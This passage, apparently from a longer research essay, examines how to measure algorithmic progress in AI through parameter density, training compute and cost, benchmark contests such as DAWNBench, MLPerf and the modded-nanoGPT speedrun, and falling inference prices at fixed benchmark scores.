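A larger problem for anyone who wants a rate of algorithmic progress is that the definition fixes the reference model's training data at one trillion tokens but lets the new model train on any amount. An invented example shows the effect. Let the reference family follow

L = N^(−1/3) + 0.5·D^(−1/3),

with N in billions of parameters and D in trillions of tokens. A developer uses exactly this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and gets a loss of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. With one trillion tokens, the same method needs 64 billion parameters for that loss, since 0.25 + 0.5 is also 0.75. The new model therefore has a density of 8 although nothing about the method has changed.

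Nor has it saved any training compute. For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6·N·D,

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training computes the corrections. Both models in the example come to 3.84 × 10^23 FLOP.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data, noting that Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Comparing DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) with Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) shows the effect on parameter count. The two models have similar reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The match is approximate because each developer ran its own tests and DeepMind never released Chinchilla for others to check.

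| | Chinchilla | Llama 3 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion | 8.8-fold fall |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion | 10.7-fold rise |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2-fold rise |
| Inference compute per token (2N) | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP | 8.8-fold fall |

The two models are about 25 months apart. Over that time, the number of parameters needed to reach this score halved every eight months, but the training compute needed didn't fall. Methods may still have improved, because Meta wasn't trying to reach the score with as little training compute as possible. It trained a small model for much longer than that would have required, so that the model would take less compute to run. Those savings offset the extra 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training once the model has processed about 1.1 trillion tokens for its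 users, which a popular model can easily do.

Xiao and colleagues also found that, on MMLU alone, density grew about 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 than before. They credit more investment and more open models, but the same shift in priorities may explain part of the increase. They describe a move towards smaller models trained on more data as the cost of running models overtook the cost of training them. That move would raise density even if methods improved at a constant pace.

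### Skills and stored facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) questions whether density rises for everything a model can do. A model can learn a procedure for solving equations that uses fewer parameters. But it has to store the founding year of an obscure museum, because the year can't be inferred from other facts it has stored. Earlier studies that Li cites estimate that a language model can store two to four bits of such knowledge per parameter.

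Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested models of known size on them. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. If density for this kind of knowledge also doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed model size should rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

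Li's claim that this falsifies the densing law is too strong. Xiao and colleagues fitted their line to the densest model at each date, whereas Li's estimate describes models in general. Li also accepts that the law holds for reasoning and following instructions. The selection of questions favours a link with size, because Li dropped any question that a weaker model in a chosen set got right and a stronger one got wrong. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply an 11-fold yearly rate to tasks that depend on rare facts. The study is a preprint by a single author who works at a company, so it would be worth having someone else repeat it.

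### Total and active parameters

The formula for density divides by the number of parameters, N, which can be counted in two ways for many recent models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token.

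A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters fills 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, like any other model with 100 billion parameters. It uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, like an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. If it scores as well as a 40-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 4 by the active count and 0.4 by the total. A trend line that starts with ordinary models and ends with mixtures of experts could therefore rise or fall depending on which count the researcher uses.

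The right count depends on the purpose. Training compute depends on active parameters, so the formula above becomes 6 × active parameters × tokens. Memory use depends on total parameters, and factual knowledge seems to as well. Among the mixture-of-experts models Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%.

### When the count predicts running cost

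For two ordinary language models of similar design, the ratio of their parameter counts is a good estimate of the ratio of the resources they use per token, because compute per token and memory both grow in proportion to the parameter count, N. Speed also depends on N when a chip generates text for a single user, because the chip spends most of its time reading parameters from memory.

The estimate fails for image networks, which use some parameters thousands of times per picture and others once. It can also fail for pruned models, because ordinary hardware gains little speed when the deleted parameters are scattered through the network. The estimate also leaves out how many tokens a model writes per answer. A model with half the parameters that writes three times as many tokens uses about 1.5 times as much compute per answer. Xiao and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest eventually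 basing density on inference compute instead of parameters.

The ratio of two models' parameter counts equals the ratio of their training compute only if both were trained on the same number of tokens. When the token counts differ but are public, as with Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B, readers can compare training compute by multiplying each model's parameter count by its token count. When a developer publishes only the parameter count, a smaller model that matches its predecessor's score may have taken less training compute or several times more.

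## Measuring training time and training cost on real hardware

Laboratories pay for time on chips, so two training runs with the same number of operations can differ severalfold in cost. For a run on one type of chip,

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × hardware utilisation) × price per unit of chip time.

Dividing the operations by the speed gives the chip time, added up across all the chips. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

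| Case | FLOP | Peak FLOP/s | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10^21 | 10^15 | 40% | $3 | 694 | $2,083 |
| Better software | 10^21 | 10^15 | 60% | $3 | 463 | $1,389 |
| Cheaper rental | 10^21 | 10^15 | 40% | $2 | 694 | $1,389 |
| Lower precision | 10^21 | 2 × 10^15 | 30% | $3 | 463 | $1,389 |
| Method with half the operations, harder to run efficiently | 5 × 10^20 | 10^15 | 20% | $3 | 694 | $2,083 |

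Better software, cheaper hardware rental and lower numerical precision each cut the training cost by a third without changing the number of operations. The new method halves the number of operations but does not reduce the training cost.

### When fewer operations save no time

Chips take time to move numbers as well as to calculate with them. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes a second must do over 300 operations per byte read to run at full speed. Multiplying large matrices can meet this condition because each number is used in many multiplications, but adding two lists of numbers requires far too few operations per byte. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that memory bandwidth can limit the speed of a chip with a high advertised FLOP/s.

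Many image classifiers with low operation counts use depthwise layers, in which each filter works on one channel of the image data instead of all of them. This removes most of the multiplications but much less of the memory traffic. *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) timed small networks with equal operation counts. On a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most used for AI, splitting a layer's channels into eight groups more than halved the network's speed. Breaking a block into four small pieces cut its speed to about a third, because small pieces leave much of the chip idle. Both effects were much weaker on a phone processor, so the time an operation takes also depends on the machine.

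*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compares models by parameters, operations and speed, and finds that the ranking changes with the measure. A Universal Transformer has few parameters because it applies the same layer repeatedly, but it still has to compute every repetition. A mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic for its size, but its chips have to exchange data. NVIDIA describes this problem in DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. The experts sit on different GPUs, so every expert layer has to send tokens out and collect the results. With enough GPUs, adding more no longer increases the speed.

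*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is the opposite case, a method that saves time by doing more arithmetic. It keeps the intermediate results of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another, in the chip's small, fast memory, and recalculates some results instead of fetching them. In a test on a GPT-2 model, the operation count rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Lower precision also saves time without reducing the operation count. On recent chips, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the peak speed and halves the data to be moved.

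### DAWNBench

Researchers at Stanford started DAWNBench in 2017 as an open contest in training time and cost. For ImageNet the threshold was 93% top-5 accuracy, about the level of ResNet-50. These entries come from the tables that Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* published in 2018 and 2020. (A TPU is Google's own AI chip, and the V100 is an Nvidia GPU.)

| Date | Cost | Model | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
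| Jan 2018 | $358.22 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100s | TensorFlow 1.5 |
| Mar 2018 | $82.07 | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU | TensorFlow 1.7 |
| Apr 2018 | $72.40 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100s | PyTorch, fast.ai |
| Apr 2018 | $58.53 | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU | TensorFlow 1.8 |
| Apr 2018 | $49.30 | AmoebaNet-D | Cloud TPU | TensorFlow 1.8 |
| Sep 2018 | $12.60 | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU | TensorFlow 1.11 |
| Mar 2020 | $7.43 | ResNet-50 | One Alibaba Cloud server | TensorFlow 2.1 |

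Hernandez and Brown report a 184-fold fall in training cost, from an original benchmark cost of $2,323 to $12.60. They date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, but the contest's table gives September 2018. The starting point is also debatable, because the best of the organisers' own first entries cost $1,112.64 (Petrik, 2018, *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*), and from there the fall is 88-fold.

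Comparing a few pairs of entries separates the causes of the drop in cost. In spring 2018 Google trained the same model on the same hardware with two versions of TensorFlow, and the newer version cut the cost 1.4-fold. Switching from ResNet-50 to AmoebaNet-D, a model found by automated search, cut it another 1.19-fold. Between January and April the cost on eight V100s fell 4.9-fold with the same model and machine. The April entry came from fast.ai, a teaching and research group, which trained on small images at first and enlarged them later. Smaller images take fewer operations to process, so part of the 4.9-fold drop is algorithmic progress and part is better use of the chips.

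The price of chip time can change the measured training cost as much as a new method does. The fast.ai team put its actual cost at $25 in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), but DAWNBench listed it at $72.40. The team had presumably rented spare capacity at a discount, while DAWNBench applied the standard price.

Some improvements speed up training only in combination. In *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018), the organisers examined what each optimisation contributed to the best entry on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. High performance required chips with 16-bit arithmetic, software that supported it, and changes to the training procedure. Low-precision software saves little on a chip without the matching circuits, so the gain cannot be divided uniquely between hardware and software.

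Hernandez and Brown also found a tenfold fall in training compute at ResNet-50's accuracy, but dividing the 184-fold fall in cost by 10 would not isolate the contribution of hardware. The tenfold fall came from the later EfficientNet-b1, while the $12.60 entry used ResNet-50 itself, so the 184 doesn't include that gain. It may include other savings in operations, from smaller images or shorter training, but the contest didn't count operations. Even after dividing out those savings, the remainder would combine faster chips with higher utilisation and lower cloud prices.

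The contest also showed that training time and training cost can change by very different amounts. Petrik reports that by April 2018 the fastest entry had cut the original time 477-fold, while the cheapest had cut the cost 23-fold. The speedups came largely from using more chips at once. In Stanford DAWN's April tables, AmoebaNet-D took 118 minutes to train on a sixteenth of a TPU Pod, a large cluster of TPUs, and 67 minutes on a quarter of one. Four times the hardware made training only 1.8 times faster, so the total chip time more than doubled. In March 2020 an Alibaba team trained ResNet-50 in 2 minutes 38 seconds on sixteen servers for $14.42, almost twice what it paid for the same job on one server.

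### MLPerf Training

The organisers closed DAWNBench in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark they had helped to create. MLPerf Training also measures the time needed to reach a quality threshold. The rules of its main division fix the model and most of the training method, so improvements come mainly from chips, networking, numerical precision and hardware utilisation.

CoreWeave, a cloud provider, ran the DeepSeek-V3 test on clusters of three sizes in the June 2026 round. The last column gives each run's time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

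| GPUs | Minutes to threshold | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

Using four times as many GPUs cut training time by a factor of 2.7, which CoreWeave calls near-linear scaling. Total GPU-hours rose by 46%, so the record run would have cost 46% more than the slowest one at the same price per GPU-hour.

The two minutes cover only a small part of the computation needed to train such a model. At the 1,648 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second per GPU that NVIDIA reports for its own record on DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 GPUs perform about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,000 times as much.

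MLPerf's best evidence about software comes from entries that keep the hardware fixed. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the November 2026 round, software alone made AMD's systems about 20% faster and Nvidia's 20 to 85% faster, depending on the task. A FLOP count would show no progress in either case. Progress is hard to track over many rounds, though, because the tests change. The June round introduced DeepSeek-V3 and another language model, and the November round added two more tests.

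### The modded-nanoGPT speedrun

In the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, contestants all use the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, to train a language model until its loss on unseen web text reaches 3.28. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives the main track's size limit as about 124 million active parameters, as in the smallest GPT-2. The training text is also fixed, so better data can't explain the gains.

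The speedrun started from a program by Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that in May 2024 the program took 90 minutes and cost $20 to run on eight Nvidia A100s. On H100s, the next generation of Nvidia chips, it took 45 minutes. That twofold gain came from the hardware, and the speedrun's rules exclude further hardware gains.

| Date | Record |
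|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min |
| January 2025 | 3 min |
| March 2026 | 86 s |
| June 2026 | 77 s |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 s |
| 28 October 2026, as claimed by its author | 6.7 s |

The record halved about every two months up to January 2025, then about every 13 months until March 2026. The last entry cut the record sixfold. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, achieved this by giving the network hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Over the whole contest, the record's average halving time is 4.8 months without that entry and 3.4 months with it.

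Much of the early speedup came from techniques that already existed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. It credits a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adapted ideas and 1.6 to ideas invented in the speedrun. Karpathy's program simply reproduced an old model, so the contestants first had to bring it up to date. The date of a record is therefore often when someone added a known method to this program, and the early rate of improvement is weak evidence of the pace of invention.

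On a fixed machine, a shorter time means fewer operations or more operations per second. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record and found that their number fell almost as fast as the time, leaving only about a 1.1-fold gain from everything else. Brunborg's list of records is also consistent with only a small share of the speedup coming from running the program faster. While the time fell 27%, from 180.8 to 132.2 seconds, six changes that affected only how the program ran, including a newer version of PyTorch and faster data exchange between GPUs, together saved about 5%. The share is small, as Gundlach also explains, because Karpathy's program already used FlashAttention and similar software in 2024, so the largest savings of that kind predate the contest.

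Two years of work on one target loss, one model size and one type of machine also produce gains that may not carry over to other training runs. Contestants adjusted the batch size, learning rate and attention window until the loss fell just below 3.28, and the contest gave no credit for performance beyond that point. Gundlach notes that Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, doesn't expect some of the changes to work at larger scale. N-gram hints are a likely example, since a larger model trained for longer would probably learn most short sequences anyway. As runs shrink to seconds, start-up and data loading also take a growing share of the time.

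Some of the gains transfer to larger models. According to METR, Muon, a parameter-update rule that came out of the speedrun, was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Gundlach also finds similar, though slightly smaller, speed-ups at 1.5 billion parameters.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

Karpathy also tracks the cost of matching the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. The threshold is GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks. In January 2026 Karpathy reached that score in 3.04 hours, again on a server with eight H100s. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, reports a saving of about 600-fold, which implies a cost of about $72, and says that the cost falls to about 40% of its previous level each year. He attributes the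 decline to better chips, software, algorithms and data.

Gundlach tried to separate these causes for an earlier run, in which Karpathy matched GPT-2 on a different benchmark in 2024 for $672. Gundlach starts from $50,000 and divides by 10 for cheaper peak FLOP/s, then by 3 for fewer operations, mostly because of better data and fewer repetitions of the same text. That leaves about $1,670, which is 2.5 times the $672 Karpathy spent (Gundlach gives 2.25). He attributes this remaining factor to utilisation and other gains that don't reduce the operation count.

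The hardware factor of 10 depends on the number format. Gundlach uses 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which is its peak for 8-bit numbers. The TPU v3 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and Karpathy's 2024 run also used 16-bit. The H100's 16-bit peak is about half as high, which lowers the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raises the remainder to about 4.5. Gundlach also warns that the price and the number of passes through GPT-2's training data could each be wrong by a factor of four, so the remainder could be anything from negligible to large.

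METR compares Gundlach's analysis of progress since 2019 with one by Parker Whitfill. Both find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. But Whitfill estimates a 707-fold gain in speed on fixed hardware, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost. The totals differ more than ninefold even though the two analyses agree about operations, so here too most of the uncertainty seems to lie in how fast the hardware ran.

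The runs since 2024 are easier to interpret because they used the same type of chip. The cost fell from $672 to about $72, and the time on eight H100s fell from 24 hours to about 3, so lower rental prices explain little of the ninefold saving. The change of benchmark may explain some of it. By March 2026 the record had fallen to 2.02 hours, and most of the last improvement, from 2.76 hours, came with a switch to a different training dataset. That gain counts when a laboratory estimates its training costs, but a forecaster would have to remove it to measure the effect of methods alone.

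### Chip capacity and questions about cost

Peak FLOP/s can also be a misleading measure of hardware progress. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures the capacity of the chips sold so far by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Jason Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that figure with an index of how much work the same chips could do for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) explains that the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

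*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, so it depends heavily on memory. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200, a much larger advantage than in peak arithmetic.

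A forecaster who tracked only peak speed would see this work grow 1.8 times more than the chips seemed to explain, and might credit the difference to better algorithms. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity is a calculated potential. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If older chips come closer to their predicted throughput, real capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

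Whether a forecast should use cost or FLOP depends on the question. A forecast of when a university or a small company could afford to reproduce a given model should use dollars, and count cheaper chips and better utilisation along with better methods. A forecast that starts from budgets also needs dollar costs. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year, and converting that spending into training compute requires prices, peak speeds and utilisation. A forecast of how quickly researchers can finish one experiment and start the next should use run time, which researchers may accept a higher cost to shorten.

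Someone who already has a projection of physical training compute needs to know how much the FLOP required to reach a fixed accuracy has fallen. Multiplying that projection by the fall in dollar cost would count the improvement in chips twice. The price of using a finished model is a separate measure, since it also depends on what the seller decides to charge.

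## The price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score

Developers who sell access to their models publish a price per token, so researchers can track prices even for models whose size and training compute are secret. To build a price series, a researcher fixes a benchmark score and goes through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reaches the score for less than any earlier model. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these models' prices over time gives the yearly rate of decline.

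The example below comes from Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Its threshold is GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
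| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while the rate calculated from only the first and last prices is 27-fold. Neither figure describes the path well, because the price dropped 46-fold between late February and early May 2024 and then hardly moved over the next seven months.

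### Why the rates run from 9 to 900

Epoch repeated this measurement on six benchmarks, with several score thresholds for each. The price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU was among the slowest to fall, and the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest.

Much of this range comes from differences in the length of the series. On GPQA Diamond, the series for the 50% threshold starts with GPT-4 Turbo at $15 in November 2023, and the series for 53% starts with GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024. Both end in December 2024 with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, at $0.12. The total fall is smaller at 53%, but it took seven months instead of thirteen, so Epoch's fitted prices imply a fall of about 900-fold a year at 53% and about 47-fold at 50%. The three-point gap between the thresholds is also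 about the size of the measurement error. For 33 evaluations that both Epoch and Artificial Analysis (a company that tests models and tracks their prices) had run on this benchmark, the two scores differed by 2.9 points on average.

Epoch's explanation is that prices have recently been falling faster. When it removed all prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, even for scores that models had reached earlier. It adds that the fastest declines may not last. The acceleration could be real, but a shorter series also gives more weight to a single steep drop, such as the one in spring 2024.

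The series also overlap, and nine of the 21 end with Phi 4. If its developers had tuned it for this kind of test, nearly half of the rates would be too high. Epoch warns that such tuning seems to have become more common since 2024.

### Price per token and price per answer

A customer pays for every token a model reads and writes, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap answer. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, while another costs $2 per million and uses 20,000. The second is five times cheaper per token, but its answer costs 4 cents, compared with 1 cent for the first.

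Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, are the main example, so Epoch excluded them from its price study. For six of its trends, Epoch also calculated the cost of the whole evaluation and found similar declines. The two rates differed most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the evaluation fell 200-fold.

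Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced complete benchmark runs and kept the reasoning models in. They multiplied the tokens each model had used by the lowest price on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website for April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

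log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where logit(Y) = ln(Y/(1 − Y)) and t is time. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. In their main version they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

The price of running a model at a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The summary figure is a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on 13 data points and has a 90% interval of 0.7 to 32, so it is compatible with no decline.

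These rates are far below Epoch's median of 50. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they count all the tokens, they leave out the early years when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have many more models per fit. Epoch's results are evidence against the first two. Counting tokens changed its rates by at most a factor of two, though this result covers only models that don't reason, and its later data showed faster declines than its earlier data. The number of models per fit seems more important, since Epoch accepted a trend with as few as four points. Pooling different scores also affects the result. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted separate bands of scores on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest, so a single rate for the benchmark averages very different rates.

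Other estimates lie between the two studies or near the lower one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the price had fallen an average of 13-fold a year since 2023 across reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks. A September 2026 post by Roodman and Lynette Bye in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues also quote an estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another.

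### The best score became dearer

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The two trends are compatible because the record holder kept changing. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much inference, a run at the new record costs ten times more. Some SWE-bench Verified runs now cost thousands of dollars. The upward rates are rough because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark.

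Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores rose when the cost of a run stayed the same. For the models in the main version of their analysis, the logit of the GPQA Diamond score rose by 1.30 a year before adjusting for cost and by 0.68 after, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. On AIME, the adjustment lowered the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2. They suggest that the mathematics and software scores gained more from reinforcement learning, which adds to training but doesn't directly make a run more expensive.

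A price series at a fixed score measures catch-up progress. Buyers can expect to pay much less for last year's capability, but they may pay more each year if they always need the best model.

### From falling prices to better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues try to remove two causes of falling prices that are unrelated to algorithms. To limit the effect of profit margins, they keep only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should hold the price near the cost of running it. They then divide the yearly fall in the price of running a model by the yearly fall in hardware prices, which they take to be a factor of 1.43. The right-hand columns show the results of the same steps when the sample includes every model, not just those that no earlier model had beaten.

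| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond, unbeaten models | AIME, unbeaten models | GPQA Diamond, every model | AIME, every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× | 3.8× | 7.0× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× | 1.2× | 2.7× |
| After dividing by 1.43 | 3.2× | 3.3× | 0.85× | 1.9× |

The often-quoted figure of about 3× a year comes from the results of 3.2× and 3.3×. Their 90% intervals are 1.5× to 6.8× and 1.4× to 7.9×, which correspond to halving times of about 4 to 25 months. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the hardware rate.

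**Margins.** Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference between closed and open models to competition. On that reading, the top two rows imply that competition cut prices by a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. But a seller who cuts the price per token makes every task cheaper by the same proportion, so it is hard to see why falling margins should matter so much more for mathematics than for science. The cheapest models differ between the two benchmarks, which may explain some of the gap, and the intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the rest. Closed models may also have improved more at mathematics, in which case this step removes technical progress along with the margins. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* also finds smaller price declines for open models, and less variation between quality levels, but it too takes its prices from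 Artificial Analysis.

Even with competition, a hosting company may sell below cost to win customers. Because Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest price on offer, one such company is enough to set the figure. They removed prices of zero, which they took for promotions, but a price of half the cost would remain. They also left out price increases, reasoning that these mostly occur when a cheap host stops offering an old model. That is reasonable if the old price reflected costs, but not if the host withdrew because it was losing money.

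**Hardware.** The divisor of 1.43 assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing drops by 30% a year, since 1/0.7 is 1.43. Using other estimates of hardware improvement makes little difference. The source cited for the divisor is Rahman's *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and the rate in that title would mean dividing by 1.3, which would leave 3.5 and 3.6 on the two benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues put hardware improvement at about 1.5-fold a year, which would leave 3.1 on both.

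A larger error is possible if chips have improved faster at inference than their price per peak FLOP/s suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the estimate, described in the previous section, that capacity for running AI agents grew 1.8 times more in a year than peak 8-bit capacity. If the same gap applied here, the algorithmic rate would fall from about 3.2 to 1.8. This is only a sensitivity test, because the estimate covers a later period and assumes requests with a very long stored context, while a GPQA question is short.

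**Batching and utilisation.** To write one token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If fifty users are waiting, it can read the parameters once and write a token for each user, which splits the cost of the read fifty ways. A host with more traffic can therefore charge less for the same model on the same chips, and demand grew quickly in these years. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations a task needs, so this saving doesn't count, because the number of operations per token stays the same. Other improvements in hardware utilisation also lower costs without reducing operations, and the study has no data to separate either effect from the 3× figure.

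Hosts often quantise a model, storing its parameters in fewer bits than its developer used for training. As in training, lower precision cuts the cost without changing the number of operations, and the saving depends on the software and the chip. Prices can also be misleading if the cheapest host runs a more heavily compressed copy than the one that produced the benchmark score.

The choice of models affects the result most. When the sample includes every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted rate is 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, where a figure below 1 means the price rose. Gundlach and colleagues think the restricted sample is a better guide to what was possible, because many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed or skills the benchmark doesn't test. Their reasoning holds for a customer who wants only the score.

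But the restriction also produces some decline in price by itself. It compares each model only with earlier ones, so an expensive model from 2024 stays in the sample while an equally expensive one from 2025 with the same score drops out. Even if prices varied at random with no trend, the lowest price so far would fall as developers released more models. Epoch's method has the same property. How much of the 3× decline comes from this effect is unknown, but a simulation with the study's public data could give a rough estimate.

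The outside evidence that Gundlach and colleagues cite for their estimate of 3× a year is weaker than it looks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant, but that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year. The 3× is best read as the part of the price decline that neither chip prices nor the margins of closed developers explain.

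### Less training, more tokens

Reasoning models complicate the idea of a fixed score because they let a developer reach it with less training compute and more inference compute. In an invented example, two models score 70% on the same test. Their compute is approximated as 6ND for training and 2N per token for inference, as in the section on parameters. For simplicity, the example leaves out the extra training that teaches a model to reason.

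| | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tokens per question | 500 | 10,000 |
| Inference compute per question | 2 × 10^14 FLOP | 8 × 10^14 FLOP |

The training compute needed to reach 70% has fallen fivefold, while the inference compute has risen fourfold. A study of training compute would show rapid progress, but a study of inference prices would show none, because it keeps only the cheapest model and the reasoning model is more expensive to run. Counting both training and inference, the reasoning model uses less compute until it has answered about 16 billion questions.

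Ho and Berg estimate that on some benchmarks reasoning is worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. Any such estimate depends on how many tokens the model may use to reason. In the example, a limit of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per question would stop the reasoning model after 3,750 tokens, probably too few to score 70%. The least training compute known to reach that score would then still be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times what it would be without a limit. A threshold for reasoning models therefore has to include an inference budget, such as "70% with at most 3 × 10^14 FLOP per question".

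The budgets can be very large. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its reasoning model o3 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI in the high-compute setting. A dollar budget is convenient for customers, but a dollar buys more computation each year, so a fixed dollar limit becomes looser over time. A limit in FLOP avoids this, although outsiders can rarely calculate how many FLOP a closed model uses.

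### Whether several rates near 3 measure one thing

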